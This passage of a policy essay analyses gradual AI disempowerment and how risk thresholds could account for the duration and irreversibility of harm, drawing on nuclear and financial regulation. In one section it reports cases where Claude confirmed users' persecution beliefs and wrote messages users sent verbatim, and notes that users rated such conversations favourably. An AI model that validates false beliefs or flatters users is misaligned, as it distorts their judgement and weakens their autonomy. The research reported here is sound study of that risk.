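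Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and cannot say why the drops occurred. They treat falling variety as an early indicator of lock-in and a weaker condition than lock-in. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects while their beliefs stay as varied as before. A year of data cannot show whether variety would have recovered the following year.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

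*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) studies individual users rather than whole populations. The team, which included Anthropic staff and two of the researchers who made the gradual disempowerment argument, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

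One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The ratings mainly cover the potential for disempowerment, because researchers can rarely see a user's real values or what the user does next.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
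| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |

In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that governments or relatives were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

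Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average. Developers often train models on ratings, so if users like advice that weakens their judgement, neither their ratings nor competition between companies will necessarily correct it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

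The study cannot show how long any of this lasts. Privacy rules limited the team to single conversations, so they could not check whether a user still held a false belief a month later. The team treated regret as one sign that users had acted against their own values, as when users said a message they had sent "wasn't me". People who express regret have already begun to recover their own judgement. Those who never recover may never complain, so this method is more likely to find temporary harm than permanent harm.

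Sharma and colleagues say the loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent and structural than anything they measured. Even if every user in their sample recovered within a week, people could still lose their role in the economy or government.

### Why thresholds miss slow change

Many thresholds are triggered by incidents, which entrenchment may not produce. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems weakening society together, with no single defining event. The scheme by Gomez and colleagues can respond to a pattern of incidents, but a tax office whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI has no incident to report.

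Annual limits can also fail when losses are gradual. Suppose a rule requires a review if citizens lose more than 5% of their influence over government in a year, and they lose 3% of what remains every year. After 30 years they have only 40% of their original influence, and the rule has never required a review. Measuring the loss from a fixed starting date would trigger a review in the second year. But this assumes officials can measure influence, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for doing so.

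Waiting for proof that a change is irreversible is worse still, because the clearest evidence is a failed attempt to reverse it, and by then a threshold can no longer prevent the change. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" test has this weakness if staff wait for certainty before they call a slow harm irremediable.

### Acting on early signs

Governments could instead act on signs that appear before entrenchment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people still create, and the role of AI in courts and security forces. The difficulty is that useful changes can produce the same signs:

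| Early sign | Worrying explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers | Rulers no longer need troops who might refuse an order | Robots clear mines so that soldiers don't have to |
| People's opinions become more alike | A widely used AI model repeats one view | Better evidence has settled the question |
| Workers lose a skill | Nobody could do the work if the AI failed | Few people need the skill any more |

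Sharma and colleagues give navigation by the stars as an example of a skill that people with GPS can lose without losing power. Yet the US Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The navy had become dependent on GPS, but this dependence was not yet entrenched, because sailors could still relearn the skill from existing books and teachers.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 planned uses of AI would lead to entrenchment. A warning sign that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 15 dangerous uses and 98 harmless ones. Banning all 113 would block much useful change. Requiring each organisation to keep a manual fallback would be a much smaller burden, and would still keep many of the 15 dangerous uses reversible.

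Strict limits have other drawbacks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people give up under a restriction, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and that countries that hold back may lose influence to those that don't. A restriction can also entrench power. Forethought's essay warns that surveillance meant to prevent catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, would also help rulers stay in office. An agency with emergency powers over all AI development would need an end date and courts that could overrule it.

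The most useful signs would show whether people can still reverse a change, because widespread use of AI does not by itself mean that they can't. A government could require the tax office to process a sample of returns without AI every year and record how long it takes. It could also check whether courts still rule against ministers and whether ministers comply. An organisation could use as much AI as it liked, provided it kept passing such tests.

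Entrenched values are harder to test for, because no drill can show whether a society would change its mind if it had good reason to. Officials can at least monitor whether people who reject the dominant view can publish, organise and win supporters. If dissenters lose these freedoms, that is a reason to act even while most people are content.

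## Ways to write duration and reversibility into a threshold

Two invented harms show how much the wording of a threshold matters. Harm A has a 1% chance of happening each year and costs society 100 units, and engineers repair everything within a year. Harm B has a 0.01% chance each year and costs 100 units every year for 100 years, and nobody can shorten it. The units could be millions of dollars or years of healthy life. The expected loss depends on what analysts count:

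| Loss counted | Harm A | Harm B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst year only | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 | One hundredth |
| Total over time | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 | Equal |
| Total if B never ends, discounted at 3% a year | About 1 | 0.0001 × 100/0.03 ≈ 0.33 | About a third |

In the last row, B never ends, so it is worse than in the row above, but its score is lower because discounting removes more than the extra years add.

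### Total harm over time

The simplest design limits the expected total:

p × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ≤ L

Here p is the yearly probability, s₁ to sₙ are the losses in each year the harm lasts, and L is the limit. If L is 2, both harms pass with a score of 1. This design counts duration once, but it does not distinguish irreparable harm from harm that people could repair but haven't.

Analysts who discount at a rate r value a permanent loss of 100 units a year at 100/r. At 3%, permanent B scores a third of A. At 1% the two are equal, and at 0.1% B scores ten times as much as A. The choice of discount rate can therefore determine which harm ranks higher. A rate that falls over time does not necessarily give permanent harm more weight than a flat one. In 2003 the UK Treasury adopted rates that start at 3.5% and fall in steps to 1% after 300 years. Under those rates permanent B scores about 3,100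 units, slightly less than at a flat 3%, because the high early rate outweighs the low later ones.

The best argument for discounting is that invested money grows. A government that invests $100 at 3% a year will have about $438 in 50 years, so it can pay for a much larger repair then. Like Schelling's point about richer future generations, this argument works only for losses that money can repair. A regulator could discount repairable losses and report irreversible ones undiscounted over a fixed period, such as 100 years.

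In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a limit of this general kind for AI, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. "Per year" could describe either the chance or the damage. If it describes the damage, B counts for a hundredth of A. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the yearly chance of an event that does $Y million of damage in total, whenever the damage occurs.

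A total also needs a beginning and an end. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper on international escalation, describes "standing conditions", which are continuing harms that have no clear start and affect large populations. Its main example is OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. The paper suggests that regulators watch the rate and act when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would catch a sudden deterioration, but a harm that stayed at its starting level for fifty years would never trigger action. Regulators would therefore also need a limit on the accumulated total.

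### A multiplier for irreversible harm

A second design gives extra weight to the part of a harm that nobody can restore:

p × S × (1 + m × i) ≤ L

S is the total harm, i is the irreversible share of it (from 0 to 1) and m is the extra weight. With m set at 4, A still scores 1 and B scores 5, which exceeds the limit of 2. The company responsible for B would have to cut B's probability from 0.01% to 0.004%.

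A multiplier cannot make up for a poor measure of severity. If S covered only the worst year, B would score 0.05 even with the extra weight, and the company would pass easily. The irreversible harm would need to count 100 times as much to equal A.

Nobody has a neutral way to choose the multiplier m. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks 11 types of harm separately by irreversibility and duration. It finds that reversibility is highly important to utilitarians but minor in rights-based ethics, so a regulator who set m to 4 would be favouring some ethical theories over others. The best way to defend a multiplier is to base it on option value, which analysts can estimate case by case and which shrinks as people run out of things to learn.

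The irreversible share also needs a strict definition. The same taxonomy describes most financial harm as recoverable, partly because victims can receive compensation. If a threshold used that definition, a company could lower its score by promising to compensate victims.

### A separate ceiling for each class of harm

A third design sets one limit on the probability of reversible harm and a lower one for irreversible harm. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), does something similar with duration. CNSC's *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2* sets two ceilings for releases from new reactors:

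| What the release would require | Amount that also counts | Frequency must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary evacuation | Over 10^15 becquerels of iodine-131 | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Long-term relocation | Over 10^14 becquerels of caesium-137 | 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year |

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about 0.1% of it is left after 80 days. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so a tenth of it is left after a century. The ceiling for the longer-lasting contamination is a tenth as high, measured in becquerels (radioactive decays per second).

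Finland used the same amount of caesium but did not set a numerical probability. The Finnish Ministry of Employment and the Economy's *Government Decree on the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) said a severe accident must not lead to long-term restrictions on extensive areas of land and water. It also required the chance of releasing more than 10^14 becquerels of caesium-137 to be "extremely small".

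The ratio between the two ceilings matters as much as having two. Suppose a regulator capped the annual probability of reversible harms at 2% and, following Canada's ratio, that of irreversible harms at 0.2%. B, with a probability of 0.01%, would pass easily, although it lasts 100 times as long as A. An irreversible ceiling of 0.001% would exclude B.

A sliding scale avoids a sudden jump between classes. Regulators of industrial accidents use one for deaths, called a societal-risk curve:

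F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

*F(N)* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, *C* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets the aversion to large accidents. If *a* is 1, a tenfold rise in deaths requires a tenfold cut in frequency. The Dutch nuclear limit uses an *a* of 2, so the same rise requires a hundredfold cut.

A regulator could replace deaths with years of duration, so that the limit on a harm's probability is C divided by its duration to the power a. Suppose C is 1%. A, a 1% chance of a harm that lasts one year, is exactly at its limit. B is a 0.01% chance of a harm that lasts 100 years. If a is 1, B's limit is 0.01%, so B is also exactly at its limit, as it would be under a rule based on total harm. If a is 2, B's limit is one in a million, and B exceeds it a hundredfold. Any value of a above 1 therefore treats long harms more strictly than their total size would require,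 and the regulator has to justify doing so.

A similar idea appears in work on AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a model that splits harm into reversible and irreversible parts and does not reduce the acceptable combinations to a single score. A regulator could use such a model to set a limit for each part.

### A ban on a class of outcome

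A fourth design forbids any activity that could lead to a specified outcome, however small the estimated probability. Taken literally, it would forbid almost everything, since nearly every activity has some chance of contributing to a disaster.

Nuclear regulators have a workable version of such a threshold, called "practical elimination". The EU's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) requires companies to design new nuclear plants to avoid early radioactive releases, which would leave too little time for emergency measures, and large releases, which would require protective measures that could not be limited in area or time. *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), explains how a company can show that its design avoids both. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*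 (2024) gives similar recommendations worldwide.

An outcome is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if engineers can show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The ban therefore requires strong evidence. An estimate of 0.01% would not be enough, so the company responsible for B would have to change its design.

Two features of the nuclear version limit its use for AI. All WENRA countries apply it to accidents in which the plant's containment fails early, but only some apply it to late failures. A late failure leaves more time to evacuate people but can still contaminate land for decades. The approach also leaves out deliberate attacks. A ban on AI outcomes would have to cover misuse, where an attacker looks for a route that engineers have overlooked.

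Lawmakers also have to define the forbidden class. One 2026 proposal sets three conditions for a baseline of irreversibility: nobody can restore what the harm damaged, the harm changes trust or institutions across many decisions, and it spreads faster than anyone can correct it. Harms that meet all three would require preventive limits on a system's design. Repairable harms would stay under product safety law, and local irreversible ones under strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not careless.

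This baseline suits mass deception, but it is too narrow for a general threshold. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would be irreversible but would not spread through networks. The proposal might therefore leave it to liability law, even though damages could not undo the deaths.

### A required ability to stop and restore

The fifth design assumes that something will go wrong and limits how long recovery may take:

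time to notice + time to stop + time to restore ≤ T

UK financial regulators require banks and insurers to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service, expressed partly as a length of time. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. They do not have to estimate how likely the disruption is.

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), how long a disruption has lasted helps determine whether a financial company must report it, while the British rule sets a limit beforehand and requires companies to prepare for it. Gomez and colleagues list DORA's thresholds for classifying an incident as major, which include a duration of more than 24 hours, more than 100,000 affected clients and losses above €100,000.

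The Finnish nuclear decree shows why a rule should separate stopping harm from repairing it. The decree required plants to be able to cool their fuel for three days without outside power or water. After a severe accident, operators first had to reach a "controlled state", with the damaged fuel cooled and no significant release continuing, and then a more stable "safe state". Reaching either state would not clean up land that the accident had already contaminated. OpenAI's system for halting training jobs likewise addresses only how long it takes to stop.

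If T is 90 days, A fails because repairs take a year. The company could pass by storing spare parts and training crews so that repairs finish within 90 days. If the loss accumulates evenly, this would cut it from 100 units to about 25, and the expected loss from 1 to 0.25. This design makes A less harmful, while the others might only show that it is acceptable.

B fails whatever its probability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reports a mathematical result that neither catching harmful actions nor undoing their effects can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. This helps explain the limits of a restoration rule, which is most useful for harms like A and amounts to a ban for harms like B.

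### The two harms under each design

| Design | Rule in the example | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Expected total of at most 2 | Passes | Passes |
| Multiplier | Same limit, with irreversible harm counted five times | Passes | Fails |
| Separate ceilings | 2% a year if reversible, 0.001% if irreversible | Passes | Fails |
| Ban | No irreversible loss of more than 1,000 units | Not covered | Fails unless practically eliminated |
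| Stop and restore | Full recovery within 90 days | Fails until repairs are faster | Fails |

A government that cares only about the total has no reason to treat B more strictly than A. One that also wants to keep future choices open can justify a multiplier or a lower ceiling. A fails only the restoration rule, because that rule ignores both the probability and the size of a harm. In practice, the rule would need to exempt harms below a minimum size, so that companies did not spend millions preparing to fix trivial faults quickly.

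### AI proposals that could include these terms

Campos and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet quantify every harm. For the short term, they suggest describing the harm in words and limiting its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The same limit applies to a one-hour power cut and the permanent loss of a power station. A regulator could keep the 10% limit for damage that operators can repair within 30 days and set a 0.1% limit for damage that takes longer to repair or is permanent.

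Such a change would affect the safeguards a developer needs. In the framework, a risk indicator measures what a model can do, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The acceptable risk and the level of ability set by the developer determine how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose a model would have a 1% yearly chance of causing a certain harm without safeguards. A limit of 0.1% requires safeguards that prevent 90% of cases, and a limit of 0.01% requires 99%. If the developer cannot make the safeguards strong enough, it must pause development.

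*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace, step by step, how an AI system could cause harm. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The severity table covers deaths, damage in dollars, the environment and other effects. Duration appears only in the row on jobs, which counts people out of work for a year or more, and no row covers reversibility.

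If one unit is worth $100 million, A costs $10 billion and has a risk level of 6. B has a level of 4 if assessors count only its worst year and 5 if they count its full cost of $1 trillion. B ranks below A even when assessors count its whole duration, although the expected totals are equal. The severity levels are so wide that a hundredfold increase in cost raises B by only one level.

Regulators could add reversibility without changing these tables. Wisakanto and colleagues let whoever requests an assessment choose categories for the final report card, such as failures of infrastructure or public health. A regulator could request a category for all irreversible scenarios and set a lower acceptable risk level for it. Readers would then see the irreversible risks separately, and the assessor would not need to choose a multiplier.

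### Double counting

The multiplier is the design most likely to double-count, because B's total of 10,000 units already includes all 100 years. A societal-risk curve with a > 1 has the same problem if the size of the harm is its only justification. Supporters can reply that the extra weight represents option value, which the total leaves out.

Another solution is to treat permanence as a probability. For loss of control, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) multiplies the chance of a disaster by the chance that it becomes permanent, so permanence needs no extra weight.

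The paper also warns against judging the share of disasters that become permanent by itself. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of becoming permanent. A new safeguard that prevents mainly recoverable disasters lowers the chance of a disaster to 1%, but 15% of the remaining disasters would be permanent. The risk of a permanent disaster still falls, from 0.2% to 0.15%. A threshold that limited only the permanent share would rule out this useful safeguard.

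Separate ceilings avoid double counting if analysts use reversibility to choose the ceiling and leave it out of the severity score. The ban and the restoration rule avoid double counting because they do not use a severity score.

### False precision

Regulators cannot confirm very low ceilings from experience. By the rule of three that drug regulators use, they would need about 3 million reactor-years without a large release to be 95% confident that nuclear plants met Canada's limit of one in a million. The world's plants have accumulated only about 20,000. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems do not divide easily into parts like these, so an AI developer's claim to meet a one-in-a-million limit would deserve less trust.

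A multiplier adds to the uncertainty. Suppose analysts believe that B's probability is between 0.003% and 0.03% and that between half and all of the damage is irreversible. With an m of 4, the score could be from 0.9 to 15, so they could not tell whether B exceeds a limit of 2.

The best reply is to use broad bands and show the range. Wisakanto and colleagues do this with likelihood levels that mostly span a factor of ten. A regulator can also say in advance what happens when the range crosses the limit, such as requiring the developer to gather more evidence before release. CNSC cautions that analysts often deliberately overestimate hazards such as earthquakes, so if a combined total exceeds the limit, they should check for that bias before drawing conclusions.

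A restoration rule depends less on guesswork, because a company can run a drill and time the recovery. But the drill covers only the damage its designers thought of. A hospital that restores its records in six hours from a healthy backup may take weeks if the backup is also corrupt.

### Strategic classification

Developers have an incentive to describe their harms in whatever way gets them the loosest limit. The separate ceilings in the example allow a harm to be 2,000 times as likely if the developer can call it reversible. Developers also hold most of the evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the first to see a hazard but have the least incentive to report it. They add that without agreed definitions, developers in effect set their own baselines.

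Regulators could treat every serious harm as irreversible until the developer shows that it can restore the earlier state. Independent testers should run the demonstration, and the rule should specify what counts as restored. Otherwise, a company that lost customers' records could open new, empty accounts and declare the service restored.

Canada's nuclear limits offer two further defences. They use physical quantities, and whether a release exceeds 10^14 becquerels is harder for an operator to dispute than whether an evacuation would be temporary. Comparable facts for AI might include whether model weights have left the developer's servers, or whether an agent can reach the only copy of a database. The limits also apply to the sum of all accident sequences, so a company cannot comply by dividing one likely accident into a hundred unlikely ones.

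Analysts can also manipulate estimates of total harm by changing the discount rate or the number of years they include, so the regulator should set both. A ban is harder to evade once the class it covers is clearly defined, so companies will concentrate on narrowing that definition while lawmakers are writing it.

### Tiny probabilities

A large enough harm can dominate an expected total even when it is almost certain not to happen. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10 trillion units scores 10, ten times as much as A. A regulator who followed such scores could spend the whole safety budget on far-fetched scenarios. But people could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that some researchers therefore prioritize preventing unlikely disasters, while others disagree about how much attention such disasters deserve.

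One remedy is to ignore probabilities below a floor. In the table by Wisakanto and colleagues, anything less likely than one in a trillion has a risk level of 0, however severe. The next level covers probabilities down to one in 100 million, and the published table has no level for probabilities between those two figures, where many disputed scenarios would fall. A floor can also hide a real risk, because a thousand separate scenarios that each have a one-in-100-million chance add up to about one in 100,000. Regulators should therefore apply the floor to the sum of the scenarios, as Canada does with its ceilings.

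Separate ceilings handle tiny probabilities better than totals do. A harm with a one-in-a-trillion chance falls below any plausible ceiling, so its size cannot dominate the decision. But unless the ceiling gets lower as severity rises, it allows the same probability for a loss of 2,000 units as for one of 2 billion.

A ban has the opposite weakness, since it treats a far-fetched scenario as seriously as a likely one. Practical elimination is the best answer because it lets engineers use evidence to rule out a scenario. The restoration rule needs a similar filter, which the British regulators provide by asking about "severe but plausible" disruptions.

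### When acting and waiting are both irreversible

Suppose an AI system could detect new epidemics early. Deploying it would create a 0.01% yearly chance of harm B. Without it, there is a 0.03% yearly chance of an epidemic that does the same permanent damage. A ban on irreversible harm forbids deployment. If the ban also covers inaction, it forbids waiting too, and so gives officials no way to choose between the two.

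Other designs can give the wrong answer if officials apply them only to new technology. If officials count irreversible harm from deployment five times but leave the epidemic unweighted, deployment scores 5 and waiting scores 3. Waiting then looks better, although it is three times as likely to cause the same loss. Applying the same weight to the epidemic raises the score for waiting to 15.

The best reply is therefore to apply the same test to both options. If both exceed the ceiling, officials can choose the one with the lower risk, require the developer to keep reducing it, and set a date to review the decision. They should also look for a smaller step, such as a trial in a few hospitals, that would reduce one danger without fully accepting the other.

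This exception is easy to abuse, because almost any developer can claim that delay would lead to deaths. Officials should ask for the same quality of evidence about the harm from waiting as about the harm from acting. They should also check whether the loss from a short delay would be permanent. A year without a better translation tool is inconvenient, but people can still have the tool the following year.

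### A combined rule

The designs work better together than alone. With the invented figures from the example, a regulator could write:

1. The expected total harm from any one type of failure must not exceed 2 units a year, counted over 100 years without discounting.
2. A harm counts as irreversible unless independent testers have confirmed that the developer can restore the earlier state within 90 days.
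3. For irreversible harms of more than 1,000 units, the combined probability of all routes to them must also stay below 0.001% a year.
4. If refusing permission would cause irreversible harm of similar size, the regulator compares both options by the same rules and may grant permission for one year at a time.

A passes. Its repairs take too long for it to count as reversible, but at 100 units it is too small for the third clause to apply. B meets the first clause but fails the third, so the developer must make B at least ten times less likely or find a way to reverse it. The rule counts each year of harm once and uses no multiplier.

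The third clause still makes the permitted probability drop suddenly. An irreversible loss of 990 units could have a probability of about 0.2% a year, while one of 1,010 units would have to stay below 0.001%. A ceiling that tightened gradually, like a societal-risk curve, would remove the jump but make the rule harder to explain. For harms without an agreed unit, such as the loss of free elections, the regulator could follow Campos and colleagues and describe the outcome in words. The third clause would then limit the chance that election results stop determining who governs and that neither voters nor courts can reverse the change.
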